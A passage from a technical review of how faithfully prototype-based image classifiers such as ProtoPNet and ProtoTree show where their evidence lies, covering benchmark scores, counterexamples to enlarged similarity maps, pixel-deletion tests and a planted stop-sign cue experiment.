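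The correction also undermines part of what Hesse and colleagues reported in the FunnyBirds paper. They found that ProtoPNet had poor correctness and contrastivity, and thought that its poor localization and unconvincing similarities could explain this. ProtoPNet's single deletion score of 0.75 is higher than that of any post hoc method they tested on the same kind of network, ResNet-50, where the best score was 0.59. With maps, ProtoPNet scores 0.83, above all 24 combinations of network and explanation method in their paper. Its contrastivity is still weak, with a target sensitivity of 0.56 or 0.64 that is not far above chance, whereas integrated gradients, a post hoc attribution method, reached 0.98 on ResNet-50.

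Hesse and colleagues write that comparing different types of explanation in such rankings "is not absolutely fair and should be done with caution", because there may be no single correct way to turn an explanation into part importances. For example, by their formula, the same ProtoPNet network has a corrected overall score of 0.69 with boxes and 0.74 with maps, so its rank depends on which are used.

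A separate check in the FunnyBirds paper gave worse results for the boxes. Hesse and colleagues examined 1,000 patches that ProtoPNet had marked in test images. Only 51 percent touched the same type of part as the matching prototype patch, 18.5 percent contained four or five different parts, and 26.3 percent touched no part at all. Yet the network's background independence was 1.00, meaning that removing a background object almost never lowered the class score by as much as 5 percent.

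The network ignores background objects, yet a quarter of its marked patches miss every part of the bird. Some of these patches may lie on the neutral body, which is not one of the five parts, or on empty ground. Some may belong to prototypes that add roughly the same amount to every image. In other cases, the winning cell may lie beside the bird but respond to the bird itself, because its receptive field is much larger than the square it nominally covers. The mark would be in the wrong place only in this last case, and a heatmap would be wrong too, since the box follows the heatmap's peak. The counts alone are not enough to tell which of these explanations is correct.

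### Do boxes inflate completeness?

Scores on all three completeness checks fall when similarity maps replace bounding boxes. Opłatek and colleagues see this as a sign that maps are more precise, because boxes mark too many parts as important, which inflates their completeness scores.

A list of all five parts gets full marks on the first two checks without giving any information, because it always includes enough parts to identify the species, and keeping all five leaves the bird unchanged. It would also do well on the deletion check, since removing all five leaves a bare body. Hesse and colleagues introduced distractibility to penalize such lists.

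However, the two example birds that Opłatek and colleagues present are mixed evidence. For one bird, the wings and tail are enough to identify the species. The boxes include all five parts at every threshold shown, from 0.01 to 0.5, so they get full marks on the synthetic data check. The map includes the feet and wings at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.1, so it gets half marks. The boxes' score is clearly inflated here, but the map misses the tail and includes the feet.

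For the other bird, any of four sets of three parts would be enough, including the set of beak, feet and wings. At a threshold of 0.1, the map lists exactly those three. The boxes list the eyes, beak and feet, which include at most two of the three parts in any sufficient set, so the map is more complete for this bird.

Most of the excess marking remains when similarity maps replace boxes. In the corrected results, boxes mark 42 percent of the unimportant parts and objects and maps mark 39 percent, so distractibility improves only from 0.58 to 0.61. The first results showed an improvement to 0.83. If excess marking were the main reason for the boxes' high completeness, distractibility should improve much more than it does in the corrected results.

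The preservation check falls from 0.91 to 0.84. In 7 more images out of every 100, the parts on the map's list were not enough to keep the prediction the same, because the map left out something the prediction depended on. An explanation can be both precise and complete. BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches, scored 0.98 on the preservation check and 0.91 on distractibility in Hesse and colleagues' tests.

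Another problem is that the rule for listing important parts changed along with the display. The box rule measures how much of a part's own area the boxes cover, so all five parts can pass at any threshold. The map rule measures each part's share of the total similarity, so no more than three parts can pass at a threshold of 0.25, and no more than one at 0.5. The total also includes the body and the background, where the similarity may be low but still adds up over many pixels. If a display marked five equally large parts evenly and nothing else, then at a threshold of 0.25 every part would be important under the box rule and none would be under the map rule.

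Choosing the best threshold for each display reduces this difference but doesn't remove it, and Opłatek and colleagues don't state which thresholds they used for their tables. The choice might matter a lot. Between the first version and the erratum, the maps' preservation score rose from 0.40 to 0.84 and their distractibility score fell from 0.83 to 0.61. A longer list of parts would produce this pattern, but a different network could too. Isolating the effect of the display would require applying the share-of-total rule to the filled boxes as well. The combined completeness score is 0.75 for boxes and 0.74 for maps, so it doesn't favour either.

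Single deletion allows a cleaner comparison because it needs neither a list nor a threshold. It sums both displays over the pixels of each part in the same way, and in the erratum both describe the same network. However, the sum favours large parts, since a wing has more pixels than an eye. A uniform map would rank the parts by their visible area, and if large parts also tend to matter more to the network, it would score above 0.5 without locating anything. Scoring a uniform map would therefore be a useful control.

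The metric is also relevant to both questions about faithfulness. The difference between the map's score of 0.83 and the box's 0.75 measures what is lost by using the box. The map's score is evidence that the map is related to the pixels the network used, because the score comes from changing the image and running the network again. But the standard is lenient, because a map only has to put the five parts in roughly the right order. It could be quite inaccurate within a wing and still score well.

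### Error bars and other backbones

The corrected figures come from a single trained ProtoPNet and have no error bars, so they don't directly measure how much the gains would vary between networks.

Hesse and colleagues measured how much the scores of two other explanation methods varied between two training runs, on three kinds of network. Single deletion and distractibility each changed by at most 0.031, and target sensitivity by at most 0.071. In the first version of the paper by Opłatek and colleagues, the scores for ProtoPNet with maps have a spread of 0.01 for single deletion, 0.04 for distractibility and 0.07 for target sensitivity, across three networks with prototypes of different lengths. Compared with this variation, the gain of 0.08 in single deletion is probably real. The equal gain in target sensitivity is less certain, and the gain of 0.03 in distractibility could easily be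 noise. This comparison is rough because two displays of the same network share that network's peculiarities, so the difference between their scores may be more stable than the scores themselves.

The backbone, the convolutional network that computes the latent grid, makes a much larger difference. Opłatek and colleagues scored summed similarity maps on three backbones, and the erratum does not update these results.

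| Metric | ResNet50 | VGG19 | DenseNet169 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.93 ± 0.03 | 0.96 ± 0.00 | 0.97 ± 0.01 |
| Controlled synthetic data check | 0.58 ± 0.15 | 0.63 ± 0.06 | 0.58 ± 0.04 |
| Preservation check | 0.40 ± 0.13 | 0.48 ± 0.07 | 0.36 ± 0.06 |
| Deletion check | 0.66 ± 0.17 | 0.61 ± 0.10 | 0.49 ± 0.10 |
| Distractibility | 0.83 ± 0.04 | 0.76 ± 0.01 | 0.79 ± 0.01 |
| Single deletion | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.48 ± 0.09 | 0.49 ± 0.03 |
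| Target sensitivity | 0.50 ± 0.07 | 0.80 ± 0.05 | 0.67 ± 0.04 |

The single deletion score is 0.48 for VGG19 and 0.49 for DenseNet169. On those two backbones, the ranking of parts by importance in the summed similarity map was unrelated to their ranking by effect on the class score. The gap between ResNet50 and the others is about three times the corrected gain from replacing boxes with maps. Nobody scored boxes on VGG19 or DenseNet169, so it is unknown whether maps would score higher there.

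Opłatek and colleagues attribute the differences partly to receptive fields, which are smaller in VGG19, and partly to details of ResNet50's design. VGG19 did have the highest target sensitivity, but it did slightly worse than DenseNet169 on single deletion, where it should have done best if large receptive fields were the main reason a map fails to match the pixels that produced it. The researchers also see a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, citing ResNet50 as the most interpretable network and the least accurate. The table gives this little support, because VGG19 is more accurate than ResNet50 and also has a slightly higher overall score by Hesse and colleagues' formula (0.65 against 0.64, with DenseNet169 at 0.60).

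### Later scores

In *Tell me why*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) adapted the map-based scoring to four newer prototype networks, including their own ProtoFM. They spread each prototype's contribution to the class score over the image in proportion to its map. The finished map therefore adds up to the class score, and a prototype with a broad, weak response no longer counts for more than it contributed. They did not score boxes or rerun ProtoPNet.

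| Network | Preservation check | Distractibility | Single deletion | Target sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| ProtoViT | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| ProtoFM | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

ST-ProtoPNet is a close descendant of ProtoPNet, but it scores 0.52 on single deletion, which is almost at chance. Together with the results for VGG19 and DenseNet169, this suggests that ProtoPNet's 0.83 may depend heavily on the particular network. ProtoFM does well on both the preservation check and distractibility, which is another reason to doubt that precise explanations must be less complete.

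PIP-Net's target sensitivity of 0.00 is harder to interpret. Turbé and colleagues take it to mean that the prototypes fail to highlight the features that distinguish species, but even random importances would score about 0.5. The score may reflect ties, which the formula counts as failures. PIP-Net uses only about two prototypes per prediction on these birds, so its explanations for the two species may often give the relevant parts exactly the same importance, perhaps none.

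Turbé and colleagues report an overall score of 0.92 for ProtoFM and write that it outperforms all 24 combinations in the FunnyBirds paper by Hesse and colleagues, the best of which was BagNet with 0.90. But 0.92 matches the mean of ProtoFM's scores for accuracy, background independence, completeness, correctness and contrastivity, while Hesse and colleagues average only the last three. ProtoFM scores 0.88 by their method, slightly below BagNet.

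Some papers still report ProtoPNet's uncorrected results. *SIC* (2025), a paper on another similarity-based classifier, lists single deletion scores of 0.24 for ProtoPNet and 0.72 for SIC. ProtoPNet's corrected scores, 0.75 with boxes and 0.83 with maps, would put it ahead on that metric, though SIC would keep a large lead in target sensitivity. *ProtoQuant*, which shares two authors with the erratum, still gives ProtoPNet an overall score of 0.48, against 0.73 for ProtoQuant. If the 0.73 was calculated with Hesse and colleagues' formula, the correction reduces ProtoQuant's lead to 0.04 over ProtoPNet with boxes and puts ProtoPNet with summed similarity maps ahead by 0.01.

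## Proofs and counterexamples against the enlarged similarity map

Each of the 49 values in a similarity map belongs to one cell of the latent grid. Turning these values into a heatmap assumes that a cell's position in the grid shows where in the photograph its content came from. The bounding box relies on the same assumption because it encloses part of the heatmap. If the assumption is false, both mark the wrong pixels.

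### The assumption behind both displays

Chen and colleagues write that the similarity map preserves the spatial relation of the convolutional output, and that enlarging it therefore identifies the part of the image most similar to the prototype. The premise is true, since the network computes a similarity for each cell of the latent grid and keeps the cells in the same arrangement. But the conclusion also requires that positions in the latent grid correspond to positions in the photograph, which the premise does not establish. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues reason in the same way when they describe ProtoPNet, although they later object that each cell effectively draws on a much larger region.

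Carmichael and colleagues state the assumption as a rule that multiplies a cell's row and column by the image size divided by the grid size. For ProtoPNet's bird images, the multiplier is 32, so a cell two steps down and five steps across corresponds to a point 64 pixels down and 160 across. The rule is the same whatever layers the backbone has. It implies that the cell's content came from around that point (a claim about position) and from nowhere else (a claim about extent), and either claim can fail without the other.

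Researchers still rely on the rule. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes the enlarged map as highlighting the part of the image that most resembles the prototype. In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that the coordinate of the best-matching cell "precisely localizes the semantic part in the input". They present this as background on prototype networks, without arguing for it.

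### A network that marks the wrong corner

Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023), in *Keep the Faith*, prove that the claim about position does not hold for convolutional networks in general, using a counterexample small enough to work through by hand. The network has two convolutional layers, each with a single 3 by 3 filter whose top-left weight is 1 and whose other weights are 0. Both layers pad their input with a border of zeros. The filter moves one step at a time in the first layer (stride 1) and two in the second (stride 2).

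The input is a 3 by 3 image in which only the top-left pixel is lit. At each position, a filter multiplies the nine values beneath it by its weights and adds the products. Only the filter's top-left weight is nonzero, so each output copies the value one step up and one step to the left of the filter's centre.

| Stage | Top row | Next row | Last row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
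| After the first layer | 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 |
| After the second layer | 0 0 | 0 1 | |

The first layer moves the 1 to the centre. The second layer has a stride of 2, so its filter lands on the four corners of the grid and gives a 2 by 2 output. The filter copies the centre at the bottom-right corner and copies padding at the other three. Enlarging this output to 3 by 3 produces a heatmap that is brightest at the bottom right. But the bottom-right pixel has no effect on the output. Only the top-left pixel does, and it is among the darkest in the heatmap.

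The error looks drastic because the image is only three pixels wide. In a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, the same two layers would shift everything by about two pixels, which nobody would notice. But shifts add up over many layers, and one step in a late layer covers more pixels because the grid is coarser there. VGG19 has 16 convolutional layers with 3 by 3 filters. If every filter copied its top-left value, the content would end up 118 pixels too low and too far to the right, more than half the width of the photograph.

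Whether the heatmap is correct depends on the weights. With the 1 in the middle of both filters, each of the four cells copies the corner pixel at its own position, and the heatmap is correct. Both cases have the same number of layers, strides and padding, so a diagram of the architecture is not enough to tell whether a heatmap is in the right place.

### Rearranging the grid without changing the prediction

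Carmichael and colleagues argue that transposing the latent grid (swapping its rows and columns) destroys its correspondence with the image. Suppose a bird's head produces the best match in the top-right cell. After the transposition, that vector is in the bottom-left cell, so the heatmap and the box mark the bottom-left corner of the photograph. The similarity score stays the same because the network takes the largest of the 49 values wherever it is, so the class scores don't change either. Any other rearrangement of the cells would also leave these scores unchanged.

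ProtoPNet's training doesn't discourage such rearrangements, because no stage of it rewards a cell for representing the pixels at its own position. The penalty for wrong answers depends on the similarity scores. The terms that pull cells towards prototypes or push them away use only the smallest distance in each image, regardless of where it occurs. Prototype projection also searches all cells regardless of position.

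The correspondence therefore has to come from the convolutional layers, which provide much of it. These layers apply the same filters everywhere, so if the bird moves 32 pixels to the right, its features move about one cell to the right, except near the edges, where padding interferes. If the grid were transposed, the features would move down instead, and it is hard to see how ordinary training would produce that. A constant shift like the one in the two-layer network is compatible with this property of convolution, so it is a more realistic danger than a transposed grid.

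Vision transformers have less of this protection. They divide an image into patches and, in every layer, update the vector for each patch using the vectors for all the others, a mechanism called attention. In *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning*, Li, Rudolf and colleagues (2025) tried prototypes on such a network and found that they responded to the background, a "distraction problem" the researchers attribute to attention.

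### How much of the photograph a cell can depend on

The claim about extent fails more often, at least when judged by receptive fields, which cover the whole image in most backbones. Carmichael and colleagues ask whether it is then fair to say that only about 5 percent of the input contributed to part of a decision.

VGG19 comes closest to being an exception, with an average receptive field of about 70 percent of the image. The sizes and strides of its layers give each cell a receptive field 268 pixels wide, which is wider than the photograph. The average is below 100 percent only because the fields of cells near the edges extend beyond the picture. The middle cell can depend on every pixel and a corner cell on 45 percent of them, while a box around a single round peak covers 6 percent.

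Wolf and colleagues write that locality is lost after a few layers in VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks. This is too strong for VGG19, where a unit halfway through the network, after eight convolutional layers, can depend only on a square 48 pixels wide. The receptive field doesn't exceed the photograph until the last few layers. But ProtoPNet takes its latent grid from the end of the network, so its heatmaps are still affected.

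Large receptive fields also weaken a remedy that Jia and colleagues propose. To obtain localized and distinct evidence for each part, their training penalizes maps that spread over many cells and pairs of maps that activate the same cells. The resulting maps are more compact and overlap less, but two maps with separate peaks may still depend on the same pixels. Even in VGG19, the receptive fields of opposite corner cells share a square 76 pixels wide in the middle of the image, and in a backbone where every receptive field covers the whole image, all cells share all pixels.

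A natural reply is that a cell depends mostly on the centre of its receptive field, as Luo and colleagues showed for simplified networks. Carmichael and colleagues accept this in an appendix, and when they draw their own heatmaps from receptive fields, they weight the centre of each field more heavily than its edges. They report that this improves the results of a test that restores pixels in order of importance, especially when receptive fields are large. This is hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere that attributions within a receptive field are unverifiable, because if favouring the centre improves the results, the test must provide some information about how influence is distributed inside the field.

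A rough calculation can test the reply under assumptions that favour enlargement. If all nine weights of every filter in VGG19 counted equally, the influence on a cell would form a bell curve centred on the cell's position, with a standard deviation of about 31 pixels in each direction. The heatmap's peak would be in the right place, but a box 57 pixels wide, the size that results from a single round peak, would contain only about 40 percent of the influence. The weights of a trained network are not equal, so the real share could be higher or lower.

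### Bright areas that do not enter the score

Another problem would remain even if every cell depended only on the pixels beneath it. As *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) describes, the picture shows the whole map, but the score is only the map's maximum.

Suppose the two best cells lie at squared distances of 0.10 and 0.12 from a prototype. By ProtoPNet's formula, leaving out the tiny constant ε, their similarities are

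log(1.10 / 0.10) ≈ 2.40 and log(1.12 / 0.12) ≈ 2.23.

The cell with 2.23 is 93 percent as bright as the cell with 2.40, and few readers would notice the difference. Yet only 2.40 enters the class score. If a twig covered the weaker cell and raised its squared distance to 2, its similarity would fall to 0.41, but the prediction would stay the same, assuming that the twig didn't affect the stronger cell. If the weaker cell's squared distance fell to 0.09 instead, its similarity would rise to 2.49 and replace 2.40 in the score. The score would rise by only 0.10, but the evidence would come from a different part of the photograph.

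A runner-up this strong would also stretch the bounding box, and Carmichael and colleagues warn that the box's location can then be wildly inaccurate. ProtoTree avoids this problem by displaying only the highest cell, but it places that cell by the same rule, so the objections about position and extent still apply.

A bright runner-up is a defect in the heatmap only under some definitions of importance. The runner-up cell doesn't matter to a reader who wants to know which small changes would alter the score. It does matter to someone who wants to know what the score would be if the best match were hidden, because the score would fall only to 2.23. Shapley values, the alternative that Wolf and colleagues recommend, average over many such removals. If the two cells depended on separate pixels and the score without either were zero, the winner's Shapley value would be 1.285 and the runner-up's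 would be 1.115. That is 87 percent of the winner's value, close to the 93 percent in the similarity map.

The shading between cells is harder to defend, because the network never computed it. Li and colleagues point out that any gradient people see in the overlay is probably an artefact of enlargement. Carmichael and colleagues add that the smooth overlay leads non-experts to believe that the importance of each pixel has been estimated.

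### Which axioms fail, and where

Wolf and colleagues also test ProtoPNet's displays against six axioms from earlier work on attribution methods, which assign each pixel a share of responsibility, called an attribution. They call an explanation method faithful only if it satisfies all six axioms.

| Axiom | Requirement | Source of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy | A pixel that never affects the output has an attribution of zero | The map |
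| Completeness | The attributions add up to the difference in output between two inputs | The map |
| Sensitivity | If changing a pixel changes the output, its attribution is not zero | The 95th-percentile cut, and sometimes the map |
| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of other models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs | The logarithm in the similarity formula |
| Implementation invariance | Models with identical outputs have identical attributions | The map, if the grid is rearranged |
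| Symmetry | Pixels that are interchangeable have equal attributions | The map, in the two-layer network |

The paper claims that the heatmap violates the dummy, completeness, sensitivity and linearity axioms. Examples already given show that it violates the other two as well. Transposing the latent grid moves the heatmap without changing any output, which violates implementation invariance. In the two-layer network, eight of the nine pixels have no effect and are therefore interchangeable, but the heatmap makes one of them brighter than the rest, which violates symmetry.

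The failure of the dummy axiom is the most damaging because it means that a heatmap can highlight a pixel that has no effect. The two-layer network proves that this can happen. Wolf and colleagues also derive the failure from the maximum, arguing that only one cell determines the distance. This second argument is weaker because the pixels behind the second-best match would affect the score if the best match disappeared, so they are not strictly dummies.

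Completeness fails because the sum of the map's values has no fixed relation to the score. For example, a prototype with a score of 6 can have a map that adds up to 30. Rescaling the map, as Turbé and colleagues did, corrects the sum. But a map with the correct sum can still highlight the wrong place, so this failure has little to do with location.

Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure of sensitivity to the 95th-percentile cut, a heuristic threshold that discards every pixel below it, including pixels that affect the score. Replacing the box with the full heatmap would address only this failure among those the paper lists, and even then it would not always be enough. In the two-layer network, the only pixel that matters, the top-left one, gets a value of about zero on the type of map that Wolf and colleagues analyse, which displays distances with their order reversed.

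The class scores are not linear in the distances because ProtoPNet applies a logarithm between them, so neither display causes the failure of linearity. Wolf and colleagues propose removing the logarithm. The scores are, however, linear in the similarities, which Chen and colleagues display. A summed similarity map weights each prototype's map as the classifier weights that prototype's score, so it satisfies linearity with respect to the similarities.

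### From possible to typical failures

Wolf and colleagues conclude from their counterexample only that there is no general spatial dependency between the latent grid and the image. It doesn't follow that heatmaps from trained networks are usually misplaced. Training is unlikely to produce filters that all copy from the same corner, and ProtoPNet's backbones start from weights pretrained on ordinary photographs. If filters shift features in different directions, the shifts partly cancel out.

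The results on synthetic birds also suggest that heatmaps are not always misplaced. A summed similarity map that regularly marked the wrong area of the image would probably not have reached a single deletion score of 0.83. Scores on other backbones were near chance, however, so this result can't be generalized to every network.

Wolf and colleagues believe that the failure occurs in practice. They trained prototype networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and found that almost all of ProtoPNet's prototype heatmaps marked the background. From this and their theoretical argument, they infer that the network maps features to arbitrary positions in the latent grid. The heatmaps alone don't justify that conclusion, because a network that had learned to rely on something in the background would produce the same heatmaps. Distinguishing a misplaced heatmap from a badly trained network requires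 a separate measurement of which parts of the image the network used.

The standard itself can also be disputed. Under the six axioms, a heatmap that is two pixels off is as unfaithful as one that marks the opposite corner, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Many established methods also fail the axioms. According to Wolf and colleagues, gradient-based methods violate either sensitivity or implementation invariance, and activation-based methods, which include GradCAM, typically violate sensitivity, completeness or both. Wolf and colleagues also concede that their own explanations are harder to interpret, and they expect a trade-off between transparency and properties such as sparsity that make explanations easy to understand.

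Chen and colleagues could reasonably reject some of the axioms, including completeness. They offered the heatmap to show which part of the image resembles the prototype, and it can do that without dividing the score among the pixels. But they can't reject the dummy axiom on the same grounds. A pixel that has no effect on the similarity score can't be part of the resemblance that the network found, so a heatmap that is brightest there shows the wrong part of the image.

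## Deleting and restoring pixels in photographs

Proofs show that a heatmap can mark the wrong pixels, but not how often this happens in trained networks. To find out, researchers delete the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and measure how far the similarity score falls, or they start from random noise and restore the highest-ranked pixels first. They use both kinds of test to compare enlargement with methods that take the network's structure into account.

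### Four ways to trace a score back to pixels

Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, introduced prototypical relevance propagation (PRP). It adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, an older attribution method that passes a network's output backwards and divides it at each layer among the units that contributed. PRP starts from the similarity score of one prototype:

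1. Assign the whole score to the cell with the highest similarity and nothing to the other 48.
2. Divide the score among the numbers in that cell's vector. Each number's share is proportional to 1/(d + ε), where d is its squared difference from the same number in the prototype.
3. Pass the shares back through the convolutional layers. At each layer, a unit's share goes to the units that raised its value, in proportion to how much they raised it.
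4. At the first layer, use a variant of this rule that takes the range of possible pixel values into account.

Suppose a score of 7 belongs to a cell with only three numbers, whose squared differences from the prototype's numbers are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. If we ignore the tiny ε, their shares of the score are 4, 2 and 1. The shares depend on how closely the numbers match, not on their size, so a feature absent from both the cell and the prototype can receive a large share.

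SmoothGrad × input uses the gradient, which measures how much the score changes when a pixel changes slightly. Gradients vary erratically from pixel to pixel, so SmoothGrad averages them over several copies of the image with random noise added. Xu-Darme and colleagues used ten noisy copies and multiplied each pixel's average gradient by its value. They also started from the highest cell only.

Wolf and colleagues' method, ProtoPFaith, uses Shapley values. If pixels are added to a blank image one by one, a pixel's Shapley value is the average change in the network's output when that pixel is added, taken over all possible orders. Calculating this exactly is infeasible for a photograph because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of pixels. ProtoPFaith therefore describes a random selection of pixels by its mean and variance and passes these through the network in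 place of ordinary values. This requires a formula for the mean and variance after every layer. To obtain one, and to satisfy the axioms, Wolf and colleagues limited the latent values to between 0 and 1 and removed the logarithm from ProtoPNet. Even with this approximation, one image took about 90 minutes.

Carmichael and colleagues map receptive fields using only the network's architecture. Their program works forward from the input, recording exactly which pixels each unit can depend on. To draw a heatmap, it fills each cell's receptive field with that cell's similarity and keeps the highest value where fields overlap. Because the method doesn't use the network's weights, the heatmap doesn't show which pixels inside a field mattered. If every field covers the whole image, as in most ProtoPNet backbones, all prototypes have the same heatmap except for brightness. The method is therefore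 informative only for networks with smaller fields, which tend to be less accurate.

PRP, SmoothGrad and Shapley values are post hoc methods, the kind of explanation that Chen and colleagues criticized when they introduced ProtoPNet. Here they explain a single similarity score and leave the rest of the classification unchanged, but their faithfulness still needs testing.

### Deleting 2 percent of the image

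Xu-Darme and colleagues tested enlargement, PRP and SmoothGrad × input on ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They masked the highest-ranked pixels in steps of 0.1 percent of the image and recorded what share of the original similarity remained after each step. They measured similarity at the cell that scored highest in the intact photograph, even if another cell scored higher after masking. They stopped at 2 percent of the image, about 1,000 pixels or the area of one cell, to keep the masked images reasonably close to real photographs.

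The result is the area under the curve of remaining similarity, scaled so that 200 means the similarity never fell. Lower values are better. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023), the later version of the paper, reports the same test as an average share between 0 and 1 and adds a random map as a baseline. Its printed formula has the ratio upside down, but the explanation beside it agrees with the first version. The table gives the results for prototypes on their own training images, with the baseline converted to the 200-point scale.

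| Network | Images | Enlargement | PRP | SmoothGrad × input | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG19 | Cropped birds | 82 | 77 | 74 | 154 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet50 | Cropped birds | 78 | 62 | 74 | 154 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet50 | Cars | 91 | 61 | 68 | 120 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet50 | Birds | 196 | 153 | 181 | 198 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet50 | Cars | 192 | 150 | 175 | 198 |

Enlargement does worse than the other two methods in every row. The same is true of matched patches in new photographs. For these patches on birds, enlargement scores 142 against PRP's 121 for ProtoPNet with ResNet50, and 190 against 130 for ProtoTree (lower is better).

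The gap between enlargement and PRP varies widely. For ProtoPNet with ResNet50 on birds, the remaining similarity averaged 77 percent with the random map, 39 percent with enlargement and 31 percent with PRP, so enlargement achieved more than four-fifths of PRP's improvement over the random map. It achieved about half on cars, and about a twentieth for ProtoTree on birds. Xu-Darme and colleagues think the two methods are close for ProtoPNet on birds because the photographs were cropped, so even a poor guess was likely to hit the bird.

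The random map also exposes a weakness of the test. With ProtoPNet on cars, deleting random pixels left an average of only 60 percent of the similarity, so scattered black specks evidently lower the similarity even when they are placed at random. The top 2 percent of an enlarged map with one round peak is a disc 36 pixels wide, whereas PRP and SmoothGrad can select pixels in a finer, more scattered pattern. Some of their advantage on ProtoPNet may come from that pattern. On ProtoTree, however, random specks had almost no effect, so PRP's lead there probably comes from choosing the right pixels.

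### Prototypes that seemed to show background

Misplaced heatmaps can make a network look biased. To measure this, Xu-Darme and colleagues compared the top 2 percent of pixels in each map with the dataset's outline of the bird. They counted a prototype as background if less than 5 percent of those pixels lay on the bird.

| Network | Enlargement | PRP | SmoothGrad × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG19 | 15.4% | 10.0% | 11.4% |
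| ProtoPNet, ResNet50 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| ProtoTree, ResNet50 | 35.4% | 0.5% | 8.7% |

More than a third of ProtoTree's prototypes seemed to show background when located by enlargement, but only one did when located by PRP. For matched patches in new photographs, the figures were 51.9 percent with enlargement and 0.5 percent with PRP. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that enlargement created a false sense of bias.

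PRP's 0.5 percent needs some caution, because a scattered map passes this test easily. Only about 50 of the 1,000 selected pixels have to fall on the bird. If the bird filled a tenth of the photograph, a random map would put about 100 pixels on it and would almost never count as background. The later version of the paper includes a random map in the deletion test but not in this comparison. PRP's low figure is convincing mainly because PRP also did much better than the random map when the pixels it selected were deleted from ProtoTree's images.

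Together, the two results are good evidence that enlargement often missed a bird that ProtoTree was using. They don't show that ProtoTree ignored the background, since a prototype with 90 percent of its top pixels on leaves would still pass. In one of the paper's examples, the enlarged map suggests that the network is comparing tree branches, while PRP suggests that it is also using the bird. The green-leaf prototype that separates the gray catbird from the black tern could therefore reflect a real bias, a drawing error or both.

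For ProtoPNet with VGG19, however, PRP still places a tenth of the prototypes on the background, so visualizing them more accurately removes only about a third of the apparent bias.

### Measured effective receptive fields

Xu-Darme and colleagues also used deletion to estimate how much of the image a cell effectively depends on. They extended the PRP deletions to 10 percent of the image and measured how much had to be deleted before the average similarity fell below 20 percent of its original value. It took less than 2 percent of the image for ProtoPNet with ResNet50, and around 7 percent for ProtoTree and for ProtoPNet with VGG19.

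Squares with these areas would be about 32 and 59 pixels wide. Most of the similarity seems to depend on a small part of the photograph, although a cell's receptive field may cover all of it. The larger width is close to that of the 57-pixel box around a single round peak, so the usual box may be about the right size for some networks, even if it is in the wrong place.

The comparison between ProtoPNet and ProtoTree is less secure because the two compute similarity differently. ProtoPNet's similarity falls below 20 percent of its maximum once the squared distance reaches 0.19, if ε is 0.0001, the value Gautam and colleagues give. ProtoTree's similarity, which Xu-Darme and colleagues give as e raised to minus the squared distance, falls that far only at a squared distance of 1.6. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest that ProtoTree's prototypes respond to larger areas because several classes share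 them, but the formula may be part of the reason. The formula can't explain the VGG19 result, which came from a ProtoPNet.

Deletion also finds only the pixels that are necessary for a high score. Blacking out a bird's eye might ruin a match that also depends on the surrounding plumage. Wolf and colleagues, whose Shapley maps spread over much of the image, conclude that prototypes cover most of the input. This is consistent with the deletion results if a few pixels are critical and many others contribute a little.

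### Yellow squares on stop signs

Gautam and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on photographs of five classes of traffic signs, after pasting a yellow square that resembled a sticky note onto some of the stop signs. Because they had planted this cue, they knew something about what the network had learned.

In one experiment, every stop sign in the training set had the square. The trained network recognized 100 percent of stop signs with the square and 6.5 percent of those without, so it clearly relied on the square. None of the enlarged heatmaps for the ten stop-sign prototypes clearly marked it, though those for prototypes 6 and 8 seemed to cover part of it. When the researchers removed these two prototypes, accuracy on signs with the square dropped to 21.6 percent, which suggested that these were the ones responding to it. But after the researchers retrained the class weights, that accuracy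 rose to 88.8 percent, while accuracy on clean signs stayed at 38.2 percent. The two test sets differed only in the square, so the remaining prototypes must have been responding to it too, although their heatmaps didn't show this.

A second experiment imitated a backdoor attack, in which someone tampers with training data to cause a specific error later. Gautam and colleagues put the square on 15 percent of the stop signs and labelled them as speed limits. The trained network recognized only 1.0 percent of stop signs with the square. Judging by the heatmaps, a single prototype of the speed-limit class was the cause. Removing that prototype raised accuracy on these signs to just 6.5 percent, and retraining the class weights lowered it to 2.5 percent. PRP maps suggested that almost all the speed-limit prototypes responded to the square.

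These two experiments are valuable because they don't depend on how a network reacts to masked pixels. A third experiment, in which half of the training stop signs had the square, provides weaker evidence. Accuracy on signs with the square stayed at 100 percent after the removal of the two prototypes whose heatmaps seemed to show the square. Gautam and colleagues treat this as evidence against the heatmaps, but the same network recognized 94.6 percent of clean stop signs, so it could probably have identified the signs with the square from the sign alone.

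The PRP maps from the third experiment are more informative. In a test image, they marked the square for all ten stop-sign prototypes, though more weakly for some, while the enlarged maps covered wide areas beside the square. For one prototype, PRP marked both the square and the letters "ST". A single cell can depend on two separate places, which an enlarged map of that cell could not show.

Sometimes the enlarged map is in the right place but too coarse to be useful. Gautam and colleagues also trained a network on a photograph collection in which many of the horse pictures carry a photographer's watermark. One enlarged map marked the lower left corner of a picture, which contained both grass and the watermark, while PRP marked the text. Someone checking the network for shortcuts would need to know whether it had used the grass or the watermark.

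### Deleting pixels from a prototype's own image

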